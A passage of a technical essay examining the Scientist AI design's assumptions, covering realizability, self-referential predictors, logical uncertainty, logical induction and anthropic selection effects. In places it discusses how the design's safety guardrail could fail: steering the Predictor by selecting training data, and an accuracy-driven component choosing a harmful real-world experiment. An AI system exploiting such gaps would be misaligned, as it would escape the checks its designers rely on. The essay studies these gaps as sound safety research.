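The bound still holds. If 100 flips give 50 heads and 50 tails, each hypothesis has a total log loss of 83.7, and so does the mixture. A forecaster who always gave heads a probability of 0.5 would have lost only 69.3, but that forecaster is not among the hypotheses.

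Adding the fair coin to the hypotheses fixes this, even with a small prior weight. Suppose its weight is 1 in 1,000. Each pair of one head and one tail multiplies the odds of "fair" against either rival by 4/3, so after 50 heads and 50 tails the predictor's odds in favour of "fair" are about 1,770 to 1.

If a mixture has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true distribution positive weight, then with probability one its forecasts of the whole future converge to the true probabilities. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved this theorem, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses. It holds even if the world changes over time, as long as some hypothesis describes the changes. True probabilities have the lowest expected log loss, so a predictor that stays within a fixed distance of them can't keep making large errors, but one that stays close to a false hypothesis can.

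### Good forecasts, wrong explanations

Demski and Garrabrant list what can go wrong without realizability. The posterior can oscillate forever and its probabilities can be uncalibrated, as with the coin. Estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad, estimates of latent variables (facts the data do not directly show) can be bad, and the predictor may fail to identify what causes what.

Forecasts can score well even when an average computed from them is badly wrong. Suppose a flood that causes $1 billion in damage happens in one year out of 1,000, so the average damage is $1 million a year. A hypothesis that puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 has an expected log loss only 0.0014 nats a year higher than the truth, but it implies average damage of $100,000 a year. If the flood caused a thousand times as much damage, the error in the average would be a thousand times larger, but the log loss would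 be the same.

A predictor whose hypotheses are all false can forecast its observations well and still be wrong about latent variables. For example, ten newspapers might all reprint stories from the same news agency, which is right 80% of the time. The predictor's hypotheses allow each newspaper to make independent mistakes, but none of them allows copying. Since the newspapers always agree, the posterior comes to favour hypotheses on which they almost never make mistakes. After reading one newspaper, the predictor can forecast what the other nine say almost perfectly, but it is also nearly certain that what they say is true, which is wrong a fifth of the time.

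This kind of error is serious for the Scientist AI, which should report whether a claim is true rather than whether people will repeat it. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, the dominant explanations will usually involve the facts behind the claims, because one fact can explain what many sources say. They expect a misinterpreted variable to conflict with measurements, translations and contradictions elsewhere in the data.

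Direct measurements would reveal the newspapers' mistakes, but they help most when the predictor's prior already includes the right explanation. A predictor with no hypothesis about copying would have no good explanation for the data. If each newspaper independently made mistakes 20% of the time, all ten would be wrong together about once in ten million reports, rather than once in five.

A predictor can also get causal structure wrong in a similar way. In the earlier central bank example, the probability of a recession was 0.60 on the news of a rate cut, but only 0.21 if the bank cut rates regardless of whether there was a crisis. If none of the predictor's hypotheses includes the crisis, the only direct link that fits the data runs from the cut to the recession, because Bengio and colleagues do not let a later event cause an earlier one. The predictor then gives 0.60 in both cases. Its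 forecasts after actual rate cuts are correct, but its estimate of what a cut would do is almost three times the correct value. The guardrail depends on estimates of what an action would do.

### The Scientist AI's defence of realizability

Bengio and colleagues make realizability an explicit requirement. At least one causal model $W$ must be correct, meaning that conditioning the prior on it gives the true distribution $P^*$:

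$$P_0(\cdot\mid W)=P^*(\cdot).$$

They support this by pointing out that the hypotheses can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of unlimited length. They also appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Every known scientific model should therefore be expressible as a hypothesis.

This is a reasonable answer to the objection that the world may be uncomputable, though not a proof, since the thesis is about procedures, not physics. Still, a predictor that could use every scientific theory people have would already be very good. The bounded-loss result also makes the objection less serious for forecasts.

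Demski and Garrabrant are more concerned that the world is too big. They object to defining good reasoning in terms of a reasoner much larger than the world it reasons about. Allowing hypotheses of unlimited length does not answer this objection, because it puts the correct model into a mathematical prior that no machine can store, while the system that answers queries is a finite neural network.

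The guarantee also gets weaker as the shortest correct model gets longer. Suppose that model has $L$ bits and a prior weight of about $2^{-L}$, and the dataset has $N$ bits. Guessing every bit at even odds loses $N$ bits, so if $L$ is larger than $N$, the bound doesn't even guarantee that the mixture will beat guessing. A complete description of the world could easily be that long, because the dataset is only a small part of the world. However, a correct model may give probabilities for details instead of specifying them, so a short set of probabilistic laws could be enough. The difficulty would then be computing what those laws imply.

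Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior can be mistaken if the hypotheses are wrong, and that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computation. They maintain that such a posterior is still honest because it doesn't favour answers for their effects. The coin example supports them, since the odds of 59,049 to 1 for a false hypothesis are an error but weren't chosen for their effects.

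But their tests for overconfidence compare the Predictor with the posterior, not with the world. They count an answer as overconfident if it is nearly certain and the posterior probability is not. With a lead of ten heads, the posterior probability that the coin lands heads 3/4 of the time is 0.99998, so a Predictor that answered 0.999 would pass. The safety theorem also calculates the risk of harm using the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues say that whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards is a separate question. Their advice to withhold answers when uncertainty is high doesn't help here either, because the posterior has almost no uncertainty.

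The design is unlikely to fail on a fair coin, because a language that can express "1/4" and "3/4" can also express "1/2". A more realistic failure would involve two economic models that each leave out something important, where the full model is too complicated for the network to learn. The Predictor could then be very confident in whichever of the two had recently predicted better.

### Worlds that contain other predictors

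In most machine learning, assuming realizability may be unrealistic, but it doesn't lead to a contradiction. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it can when the world contains other reasoners.

For any computable predictor of bit sequences, another program can generate a sequence that it predicts badly. At each step, the program runs a copy of the predictor and outputs the bit that the copy rates less likely. The predictor gives each actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, so after $n$ steps its total log loss is at least $n$ bits. A hypothesis that described the program exactly would have zero loss. If the predictor were a Bayesian mixture that gave this hypothesis a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, its loss could never exceed $\ell$ bits. The mixture therefore can't include this hypothesis, even though it describes an ordinary program.

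Unlike the road crew in the earlier example, which had to see the map to defy it, this rival needs only a copy of the predictor, so keeping the forecasts secret does not protect against it.

Adding the rival to the hypotheses doesn't help, because the rival would then run the new predictor. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the same loop for two learning agents. If the second agent adds the first one's policy to its hypotheses, its own best policy may change to one that the first agent has not considered. Adding that policy to the first agent's hypotheses may then change the first agent's best policy, and so on. To avoid this loop, the hypotheses would have to be rich enough from the start to include the agents that use them.

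This does not make the ideal posterior in the Scientist AI design contradictory. Its hypotheses include programs of any length, some of which run neural networks. No program can copy an exact posterior over all programs, so no rival could defeat it in this way. But the trained Predictor is itself a program, so a rival could copy it. Bengio and colleagues leave the interaction of several Predictors to later work.

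One mathematical solution for ideal reasoners is a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can consult the same device. A machine can query whether the probability that some machine outputs 1 is greater than $p$, and if the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a rival machine queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes or no would be false. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the rival outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

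*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* constructs a related device, the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions about the forecasts of a mixture over machines that can consult that same oracle, and the paper proves that a consistent oracle exists. The resulting hypotheses cover all computable worlds and worlds containing agents that use the inductor. Such agents therefore have a grain of truth about each other, meaning that each gives the others' actual behavior nonzero prior probability, and their forecasts converge. The inductor leaves out programs that never finish, whereas a reflective oracle may assign them arbitrary outputs. But all agents must use the same prior and can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action.

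The construction shows that predictors can predict each other without contradiction, but nobody can build it because its agents are incomputable. According to the paper, practical approximations will probably lack a grain of truth, and it does not establish how quickly the benefits disappear without one. All the agents must also share one oracle, which makes their answers consistent in advance, whereas predictors from two competing laboratories would not share one.

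### Partial hypotheses and slower learning

Another approach is to use hypotheses that describe the world only partly. "The chance of heads is between 1/4 and 3/4" is true of the fair coin, even though "1/4" and "3/4" are both false. Vanessa Kosoy's *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017) treats a hypothesis as a set of probability distributions. It proves that, given a countable list of such sets fixed in advance, one forecasting method converges to every set on the list that contains the true distribution. For example, if every second bit in a sequence is 0 and the others follow no pattern that the predictor can represent, the method still learns to predict the zeros. The convergence is weaker than in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, but it doesn't require a complete description of the world.

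Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, applies the idea to agents. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected outcome across all distributions in the set. This makes it possible to prove results about actions when no hypothesis is fully correct, as long as one of the partial descriptions is true.

A predictor that must return one number gains less, because a set does not determine which number to report. Suppose the set allows any probability of a flood from 0.6 to 0.9. The forecast with the lowest worst-case squared error is 0.6, but someone deciding whether to evacuate a valley may need to plan for 0.9. Choosing a number from the set requires knowing which mistakes are worse, which depends on goals. The Scientist AI's guardrail could use the highest probability of harm in the set, since its designers have already specified the harm.

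Robert Berk showed in 1966 that when every hypothesis is false, ordinary Bayesian updating concentrates the posterior, under fairly general conditions, on the hypotheses with the lowest expected log loss. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, the posterior eventually settles on "3/4" and stays there, so a posterior that has stopped changing can still be wrong.

One remedy is to learn more slowly by raising each hypothesis's likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. With $\eta=0.1$, a lead of ten heads gives odds of 3 to 1 instead of 59,049 to 1, and a forecast of 0.625. The bound on the extra loss grows tenfold, to $-\log\pi(h)/\eta$. Slower learning only delays the problem, since a lead of 100 heads, which is common after 10,000 flips, brings the odds back to 59,049 to 1. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen proposed choosing $\eta$ from the data after finding that standard Bayesian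 regression can do badly when its assumptions about noise are wrong.

People can also look for the missing hypothesis. If they collected all the flips with forecasts near 0.75, they would see that about half landed heads, and could add a fair coin to the prior. The same check would reveal no problem with the predictor that reads ten newspapers, because it forecasts what they print almost perfectly.

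## Can a predictor with limited computation have sound probabilities?

A true hypothesis is little use to a predictor that can't work out what it implies. For example, a few lines of code define every digit of π, so no evidence about the world is missing when predicting the digit at position $10^{100}$. The exact posterior gives one value a probability of 1 and the other nine a probability of 0, but nobody has the computing power to find out which value it is. A sensible reasoner would give each value about 1/10. Picking a value at random, giving it 0.9 and splitting the rest evenly would result in an expected log loss of 4.06, compared with 2.30 for the even spread.

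Logical omniscience means knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs. Standard probability theory assumes it, because logically equivalent statements must have the same probability. If the digit is a 7, then "the digit is a 7" is equivalent to "0 = 0" and must have probability 1. The answer 1/10 therefore breaks the rules of probability, even though it is the best anyone can do.

Alexei, the video game player, is omniscient in this sense because he is never unsure what a given game would do. Emmy often is unsure, and when she finishes a long calculation she learns something without observing anything new. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that she must update in ways that don't fit the standard Bayesian framework. Uncertainty about what follows from one's beliefs, due to limited computation, is called logical uncertainty.

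### Why no algorithm can know every consequence

With enough time, a computer could find the digit. But no amount of time would let it assign consistent probabilities to all mathematical sentences. A probability distribution consistent with all the consequences of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, must give 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to every refutable one. An algorithm that could compute such a distribution could also sort provable sentences from refutable ones by checking whether each probability is above 1/2.

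No algorithm that always finishes can do this sorting. If such a sorter existed, someone could write a program that runs it on the sentence "this program outputs 1", then outputs 0 if the result is "provable" and 1 otherwise. Peano arithmetic can prove the output of any program that finishes, so the sorter would have put this sentence in the wrong group. The rival program in the last section is built the same way, to make any computable predictor fail.

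The Scientist AI Predictor accepts only queries up to a fixed length, which avoids the contradiction. The number of such queries is finite, so a table of correct answers exists, but no general method can compile that table for every length limit.

### True theorems in a misleading order

One compromise is to start with a prior that respects only the logic of "and", "or" and "not", which a computer can check, and to apply Bayes' rule whenever someone proves a theorem. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that a "troll" who chooses which theorems to prove, and in what order, can then push the probability of an unsettled sentence up and down as far as they like without stating anything false.

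The simplest version of the proof is mainly Garrabrant's. Let $x$ be the unsettled sentence, and let $P$ be a computable prior that gives every theorem a positive probability.

1. There is a theorem $y$ for which $P(y\mid x)$ is at most 1/2. Otherwise every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given $x$, every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2, and $P$ would provide the impossible sorter.
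2. The troll proves "if $x$, then $y$". This is a theorem because $y$ is.
3. The reasoner rules out the cases in which $x$ is true and $y$ is false. All of these are cases in which $x$ is true, so the odds of $x$ fall:

$$\frac{P(x\mid x\to y)}{P(\neg x\mid x\to y)}=P(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{P(x)}{P(\neg x)}.$$

Each step at least halves the odds, so ten steps take $x$ from even odds to less than 1 in 1,000. The troll can then switch to theorems of the form "if not $x$, then $y$", each of which at least doubles the odds. If each of the first ten steps exactly halved the odds, twenty doublings bring the probability of $x$ to 99.9%. The troll can continue forever if $x$ can be neither proved nor refuted. If someone does eventually prove or refute $x$, the reasoner may have been almost certain of the wrong answer until then.

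A strange consequence is often a good reason to be less confident in a claim. Demski's example is the Banach–Tarski paradox, a proof that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The proof uses the axiom of choice, so learning about the paradox may make someone doubt the axiom. But every unsettled sentence has endless consequences the reasoner hasn't yet recognised, so someone can always find more that count against it.

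Demski is less worried about malicious people than about the reasoner's own theorem prover, which also produces proofs in some order. *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* sketches a proof that the order need not be clever to mislead the reasoner. For a related kind of prior, which updates on the fact that a theorem is provable, a troll can simply go through all the theorems $y$ and prove "if $x$, then $y$" for each one. This misleads the reasoner even if the troll's routine is predictable and the reasoner has far more computing power.

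### Taking the order into account

When Demski discussed the problem at MIRI, someone suggested that the reasoner's mistake was to ignore how the evidence was selected. If a person shows you red balls from a ball pit, you should draw different conclusions depending on whether they picked the balls at random or looked for red ones.

Sam Eisenstat later found a prior along these lines, which Demski describes in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The reasoner assumes that nature draws sentences one at a time from a fixed distribution $\mu$, skipping any that contradict earlier ones by simple logic. When someone proves a sentence $s$, the reasoner updates on "the $n$th sentence shown was $s$" instead of just on $s$. While $x$ is unsettled, either $x$ or $\neg x$ could be the next sentence, so the probability of $x$ can't fall below $\mu(x)$ or rise above $1-\mu(\neg x)$. The probabilities also converge,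 and the limit depends only on which sentences nature eventually shows, not on their order.

This protection is limited. A reader of *An untrollable mathematician illustrated* pointed out that the values of $\mu$ must add up to 1. At most 100 sentences can therefore have a $\mu$ of 0.01 or more, and the bounds would allow the probability of any other sentence to fall below 1%. Another commenter noted that the prior never adapts to a troll's habits, because it always models the next sentence as a draw from the same distribution. Even the check for simple contradictions can take exponential time.

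A predictor trained on published mathematics has a milder version of this problem, because mathematicians don't publish theorems at random. People who doubt a conjecture look for its strange consequences, while people who believe it verify more cases. Marking the records doesn't help, because everything a troll proves is true, and the Scientist AI design treats proven statements as factual observations.

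The design's ideal posterior has some protection of Eisenstat's kind, because it conditions on which statement was selected for each record as well as on the statement's truth. To benefit from this, the trained network would have to learn how mathematicians choose what to prove. Bengio and colleagues think it would be difficult to steer the Predictor by selecting data, but they leave such attacks out of their analysis. Demski's theorem doesn't settle whether the network can be steered this way, because training a neural network differs from applying Bayes' rule to one theorem after another.

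### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, replaces Bayes' rule with a simulated market. Every day, the algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences by setting their prices between 0 and 1. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A theorem prover gradually publishes proofs. The traders are programs that decide what to buy and sell at given prices, and each must run in time polynomial in the day number.

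A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. Prices meet the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit them. The algorithm achieves this as follows:

1. It lists all the traders and takes more of them into account each day, with a limit on what each can lose.
2. It combines their trades into those of a single "supertrader".
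3. It looks for prices at which the supertrader doesn't want to trade. Such prices exist because traders must respond to price changes without sudden jumps, which is also why a self-consistent forecast exists when readers respond without jumps.

Suppose that on each day $n$ the market prices the sentence "the digit of π at position $10^n$ is a 7" at 0.15. If a tenth of these digits are 7s, a trader who sells a share each day earns 5 cents a day on average. By starting small and staking only part of its budget, the trader can keep its risk bounded while its gains grow without limit. Prices that meet the criterion must therefore move toward 0.10, or follow a pattern in the digits if some efficient method can find one. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same method, explains that we should generally expect good reasoning from the market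 because a trader could profit if prices did not reflect a pattern that a polynomial-time method could find.

The troll also can't keep the market's prices swinging forever. If a price swung between 0.3 and 0.7 forever, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, making 40 cents a share each time. The price of every sentence must therefore converge, whatever order the proofs arrive in. In the limit, the prices are consistent with all the consequences of the axioms. This doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility result, because the algorithm computes each day's prices but never the limit.

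The probabilities are also calibrated in the long run, so about 80% of the sentences given a probability near 0.8 turn out to be true. However, the theorem guarantees only that the calibration error keeps returning close to zero, and it may grow in between if the answers arrive very late.

None of this guarantees anything about the prices on a particular day. The market would still meet the criterion if we replaced its first million days of prices with nonsense, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a limited number of days. The algorithm is also far too slow to be practical. To enforce the traders' budgets, it has to consider every way of assigning true or false to the unsettled sentences that the proofs so far allow. For 300 sentences, there can be up to $2^{300}$ such combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

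### Training toward an omniscient target

Bengio and colleagues train their Predictor toward the exact posterior, which gives any deductive consequence of the data a probability of 1. They don't assume that the Predictor can recognise all these consequences, since that may take a lot of computation. If the question is whether the distant digit of π is a 7, the target is 0 or 1. The sensible answer of 0.1 is therefore off by 0.1 if the digit isn't a 7 and by 0.9 if it is.

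Whether training leads to the sensible answer depends on the error measure. Suppose the network can't tell distant digits apart and gives the same answer $q$ whenever it has to say whether one is a 7. Its average squared error is

$$0.1(1-q)^2+0.9q^2,$$

which is lowest at $q=0.1$. Its average absolute error is

$$0.1(1-q)+0.9q=0.1+0.8q,$$

which is lowest at $q=0$. Trained on absolute error, the network would be certain that the digit is not a 7, and equally certain that it is not any of the other nine values. Both measures reach zero only if the Predictor agrees with the posterior on every query, which is the condition Bengio and colleagues set for making the posterior the training target. With unlimited computation, either measure would give the right answers. A limited predictor needs the stronger condition that the error measure is a proper scoring rule.

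Their result on overconfidence also depends on the Predictor eventually finding the answers. They prove that, with enough training, the Predictor will almost never be nearly certain of something when the posterior is not. But the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on almost all the queries it will receive. The result follows because an overconfident answer is by definition some distance from the posterior. For the digit of π, converging to the posterior means finding the digit. A Predictor that always answered 0.1 would violate the assumption, yet it would never be overconfident. A limited predictor needs this kind of caution, and the proof doesn't show that training produces it.

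Bengio and colleagues also recommend safety margins based on the size of the approximation error. This works if the Predictor's answers are within, say, 0.02 of the posterior. But if the harm depends on whether a piece of code contains a flaw that nobody has had time to find, the posterior is close to 0 or 1. A well-calibrated answer of 0.1 may then differ from it by almost 0.9, and a margin that large would block nearly everything.

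They leave the measurement of computational uncertainty to future work, and their safety argument excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by limited computation. But one computational mistake can affect many answers in the same way. For example, a predictor that wrongly believes an encryption method is secure will underestimate the risk every time someone relies on it.

### Calibration on questions with known answers

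The choice of error measure matters in practice too. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model with about 7 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems and state its confidence $q$ in each answer. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the stated confidence. They subtracted the squared error of $q$. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, honestly stating $q=p$ earns an average reward of

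$$p-p(1-p)=p^2,$$

so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. On test problems in mathematics, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.26 with the usual reward and 0.10 with theirs. Accuracy was about the same.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported much worse results. Its benchmark has 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, about two fifths of them in mathematics, and the models had to state their confidence in each answer. OpenAI's o1 answered about 8% correctly, and every model in the original test had a calibration error above 70 percentage points. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these.

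Part of that error arises because the organisers kept only questions that leading models had failed to answer. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 100 wrong. On a test of only those 100, it would have 90% confidence and no correct answers. As with the troll, the selection is misleading even though each question is fair.

Both tests use questions whose answers somebody knows. Open conjectures differ from these because mathematicians have tried to settle them and failed. A model well calibrated on solved problems could therefore be badly calibrated on open ones.

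### Choosing what to compute

The Predictor can't consider every statement that bears on a query, so the Explainer has to select a few. For a predictor with perfectly consistent probabilities, the selection would make no difference. For any lemma $z$, the rules of probability require that

$$Q(y)=Q(z)\,Q(y\mid z)+Q(\neg z)\,Q(y\mid\neg z).$$

A limited predictor will not satisfy this for every lemma. Suppose the Predictor directly gives a conjecture a probability of 0.5. The Explainer then proposes a lemma that the Predictor gives a probability of 0.9, and the Predictor gives the conjecture 0.8 if the lemma is true and 0.1 if it is false. The combined probability is 0.73. With another lemma, the corresponding numbers might be 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, for a combined probability of 0.32.

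Bengio and colleagues rely on the Predictor to check each statement the Explainer proposes. But in this example, the choice of lemma more than doubles the final answer, even if the Predictor evaluates every statement as well as it can. Averaging over several sets of statements helps only if the Explainer isn't consistently biased towards one kind of lemma. Training does penalise inconsistent answers, and the more inconsistencies it removes, the less the Explainer can influence the result.

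Selecting a lemma is an action in the ordinary sense, since the Explainer has alternatives and the result depends on which one it takes. Alexei never has to make such choices because he doesn't optimise his own thinking. The Explainer also faces a small version of the problem with rate cuts that nobody makes. If it wrongly learns that a kind of argument is useless, it stops trying that kind and never discovers the mistake. But it can experiment much more easily than a central bank, because a failed proof sketch wastes only computing time.

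These choices require a goal, but the goal can be accuracy. Bengio and colleagues say that any learned component that selects tools, such as searches or simulations, should be judged only by whether it lowers training error. Someone must still decide which errors matter most, because an hour of computing time used for a flood forecast is not available for a question about film history. In the Scientist AI design, the training objective is a weighted average over queries, and the designers choose the weights, including a minimum for queries about safety. The Predictor's accuracy on floods therefore depends on the designers' preferences, even though the Predictor needs none of its own.

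Choosing computations only for accuracy can also cause harm once tools can affect the outside world. A proof search has almost no effects beyond the computer, but a laboratory experiment could have serious ones. A component that counted only accuracy would still choose the experiment if it reduced the error more. Bengio and colleagues allow tools only when they reduce the error on the current query. The experiment would meet that condition, so the scaffold would need a separate rule to forbid it.

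## Does a predictor have to model itself and its place in the world?

A predictor with limited computing time has to leave most of the world out of its calculations, but it may not be able to leave itself out. Demski and Garrabrant include three related difficulties among their world-model problems. A complete model of a world that contains the predictor would also contain a complete model of the predictor. A theory of the physical world does not specify which events in it are the predictor's inputs. If the world contains several copies of the predictor, the theory also does not specify which copy is receiving those inputs.

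### A model inside the thing it models

An exact self-model would fill the predictor's whole memory, which is why Demski and Garrabrant say that an agent "can't fit inside its own head". However, a program can refer to its own code without storing a second copy, by using the same file as both instructions and data. Time is a stricter limit than storage. To predict its exact answer, a predictor has to do the calculation that produces that answer, so it can't get the result early. If the query is about the predictor's answer to that same query, the calculation has to start by running itself, and it never finishes.

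A predictor needs much less computation to model itself approximately than exactly. Suppose it takes one second per query, and a user asks what share of its answers to a million queries will be above one half. Computing every answer would take 11.6 days. Computing a random sample of 1,000 would take 17 minutes and usually give the share to within about three percentage points.

A predictor doesn't need a model of itself for most queries. The weather in Montreal, for example, doesn't depend on the predictor's weights. A self-model matters when the outcome depends on the predictor's own answers or on other systems that run similar code. In the second case, a self-model can also be an advantage. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that worlds containing similar agents have shorter descriptions, so under a prior that favours short descriptions, an agent's own behaviour is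 evidence about the others. The reflective oracle is still the known idealised treatment of exact self-reference.

### Which events are the inputs?

*Science in a Very Large Universe*, by Srednicki and Hartle (2009), distinguishes third-person predictions, which are about the world, from first-person predictions, which are about what a particular observer will see. Solomonoff induction makes first-person predictions, because it forecasts its own next observation.

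Suppose this stream comes from a camera that sends a 1 when its picture is mostly red and a 0 otherwise. A physical theory describes surfaces, light and electric charges. To predict the next bit from that theory, the predictor also needs a rule that identifies this camera in the world and specifies which state of its sensor counts as a 1. Demski and Garrabrant call such a rule a bridging hypothesis. Bridging hypotheses are one possible approach to naturalized induction, the problem of learning a model of the world that includes oneself. They aren't sure it is the right approach, partly because babies don't seem to learn by first imagining a world from outside and then finding themselves in it.

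In Solomonoff induction, every program must output the predictor's observations, so a program that simulates a whole world must also contain instructions for extracting them. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that every theory of everything needs such instructions in addition to its description of the world, and calls this second part observer localization. By his rule, as *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) summarises it, the best theory is the one whose two parts have the shortest combined length.

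Hutter uses an extreme example to show why the second part matters. Writing the whole numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) produces a string that contains every finite string. If a finite string can describe our universe, this one contains that description, and a few lines of code can generate all of it. But as a theory, the string predicts nothing until someone specifies where in it to look, which takes about as much information as writing out the universe directly. Ordinary theories need far less information to specify a location. Picking out one of eight planets takes 3 bits, and picking out one of 100 billion stars takes about 37.

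*Law without law* (2017) instead starts from the first-person question "what will I see next?" It applies Solomonoff induction whenever an observer asks this, then tries to explain why observers should expect to find an external world with simple laws.

The Scientist AI Predictor has no camera of its own and assigns probabilities to third-person statements, such as "The camera in room 37 showed red at noon on May 3rd". People and software provide the bridge from sensor readings to recorded statements, and they can make mistakes. If the camera has a faulty sensor, "the camera showed red" is still true, but a record that says "the room was red" may be false, and the Predictor would take it as given. Bengio and colleagues expect rare errors of this kind and recommend data checks and more frequent abstention. Questions also need a bridge, because "Is it raining here?" has no definite meaning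 for the Predictor until the scaffold fills in the place and time.

### One query, two predictors

Imagine 100 sealed rooms, each with a camera and a computer. Either all the rooms are red, or ten randomly chosen rooms are red and the rest are blue. Each possibility has a prior probability of 1/2. A camera shows red, and someone asks how likely it is that the room next door is red too.

First, let every computer run a copy of the same first-person predictor. All that each copy knows about its location is what its camera shows. If a copy assumes that it was equally likely to be in any of the 100 rooms, seeing red was certain if all of them are red and had a probability of 0.1 otherwise. The odds that all the rooms are red rise to 10 to 1, and the probability that the next room is red is

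$$\tfrac{10}{11}\times1+\tfrac{1}{11}\times\tfrac{9}{99}\approx0.92.$$

A copy could also reason that some camera was bound to show red in either case, and assume only that it is equally likely to be any of the copies that see red. The odds then stay even, and the answer is

$$\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times\tfrac{9}{99}\approx0.55.$$

Srednicki and Hartle analyse a similar model, in which a universe passes through red and blue cycles. An observer could be any of several copies, and they call the probabilities of being each one the xerographic distribution, after photocopying. The laws of physics do not determine this distribution. *The Observer Strikes Back* (2015) says that when the observer's data occur in more than one place, a third-person theory makes no first-person predictions unless such a distribution is assumed.

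Srednicki and Hartle propose testing these assumptions against observations, like any others, but that doesn't help much here. If only ten rooms are red, the second assumption gives seeing red a probability of 1 and the first gives it 0.1. The second fits better only because it already assumes the observation, and Srednicki and Hartle themselves call such a comparison trivial.

Another question is whether a theory becomes more probable because it contains more copies of the observer. Under Solomonoff's prior it doesn't, at least in a simple case. Suppose that a world takes $\ell$ bits to describe and contains $n$ copies, and that pointing to any one of them takes $\log_2 n$ more bits. Adding up the weights of all $n$ programs gives

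$$n\times2^{-(\ell+\log_2 n)}=2^{-\ell},$$

which is the same as for a world with one copy and a description of the same length. In practice, some places are easier to describe than others, so the prior gives more weight to being there. This also matters for simulated observers, which could be a source of hostile hypotheses.

The Scientist AI Predictor can be given the query "Room 38 is red" with a dataset that contains the record "The camera in room 37 showed red". The Predictor has to account for why the dataset contains a record about room 37, but it doesn't have to determine which copy it is.

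If an inspector drew a room number at random and reported whatever the camera there showed, this record is ten times as likely when all the rooms are red as when only ten are, and the answer is 0.92. If the inspector instead chose at random among the red rooms, the record has a probability of 1/100 when all the rooms are red. When only ten are, room 37 is red with probability 1/10 and the inspector then chooses it with probability 1/10, so the probability of the record is again 1/100. The record is equally likely either way, so the answer is 0.55. The two selection rules give the same numbers as the two assumptions about copies.

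### How the records got there

The Predictor's target conditions on the choice of each record as well as on its truth, and Bengio and colleagues use separate selection variables to express this. For the $i$th record, the variable $X_i$ identifies the selected statement, and $v_s$ is 1 if the statement $s$ is true:

$$\bigwedge_{i=1}^{n}\big(X_i=x_i\ \text{ and }\ v_{x_i}=1\big).$$

This target can give either of the two answers about room 38, depending on the prior over selections, and the paper places few restrictions on that prior. The paper also treats the selection variables as exogenous, meaning that its causal models contain no mechanism that produces them. When an inspector looks for red rooms, which record they select depends on the colour it reports, and the prior has to include that dependence because the causal models don't.

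The Predictor has some advantages over a computer in a sealed room. Its data may include the inspector's instructions. Records from other rooms also help, because a dataset containing eleven different red rooms rules out the possibility that only ten are red, however the inspector chose them.

Some selection effects remain no matter how many records people collect. All human records come from a planet where no catastrophe has killed the people who keep them. Even if such catastrophes were common on planets like Earth, survivors would find none in their own past. Whether human survival is evidence that these catastrophes are rare depends on whether one treats Earth as a random draw from all such planets or only from those with survivors. This is the same choice as in the red rooms example, except that there is no inspector to ask.

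In a large enough universe, even names become ambiguous. Srednicki and Hartle note that all of our data might exist in many places, which differ in ways we can't detect from the data. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" could be true near one copy of the data and false near another. Bengio and colleagues assume that every statement describes a definite property of the world, so they would need to specify which Montreal this one refers to. Srednicki and Hartle add that the problem disappears if the data are unique, which is a safe assumption for most practical forecasts.

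### Statements about released answers

The layered language that lets users ask about released answers also determines what the Predictor can represent about itself. It starts with a set $\mathcal S_0$ of ordinary statements. At each level, $\mathcal L_k$ contains the queries that users can form from the statements available so far with "and" and "not". The next level adds statements about the released answers to those queries:

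$$\mathcal S_{k+1}=\mathcal S_k\cup\{\text{digit } b \text{ of } \widetilde Q_n(y\mid x)\text{ is 1}\;:\;x,y\in\mathcal L_k\}.$$

Here $b$ picks out one binary digit of the answer, and $n$ is the number of records the Predictor learned from. The first digit after the binary point is 1 when the answer is at least one half, so "The system releases a forecast of at least 50% for a bank run" is a single new statement. An extra digit shows whether the system released a number.

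The levels rule out one kind of paradox. A query in this notation can refer only to answers from lower levels, so it can't say "The released answer to this query is below one half". A query in ordinary English could still refer to its own answer indirectly, as in "The next number on the laboratory's screen will be below one half", which would bring back the problem of answers that change what they predict.

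The label $n$ lets the Predictor distinguish its own answers from those of earlier and later versions. Its causal models can include an earlier version's answers, but not its own, as causes of the data it learned from.

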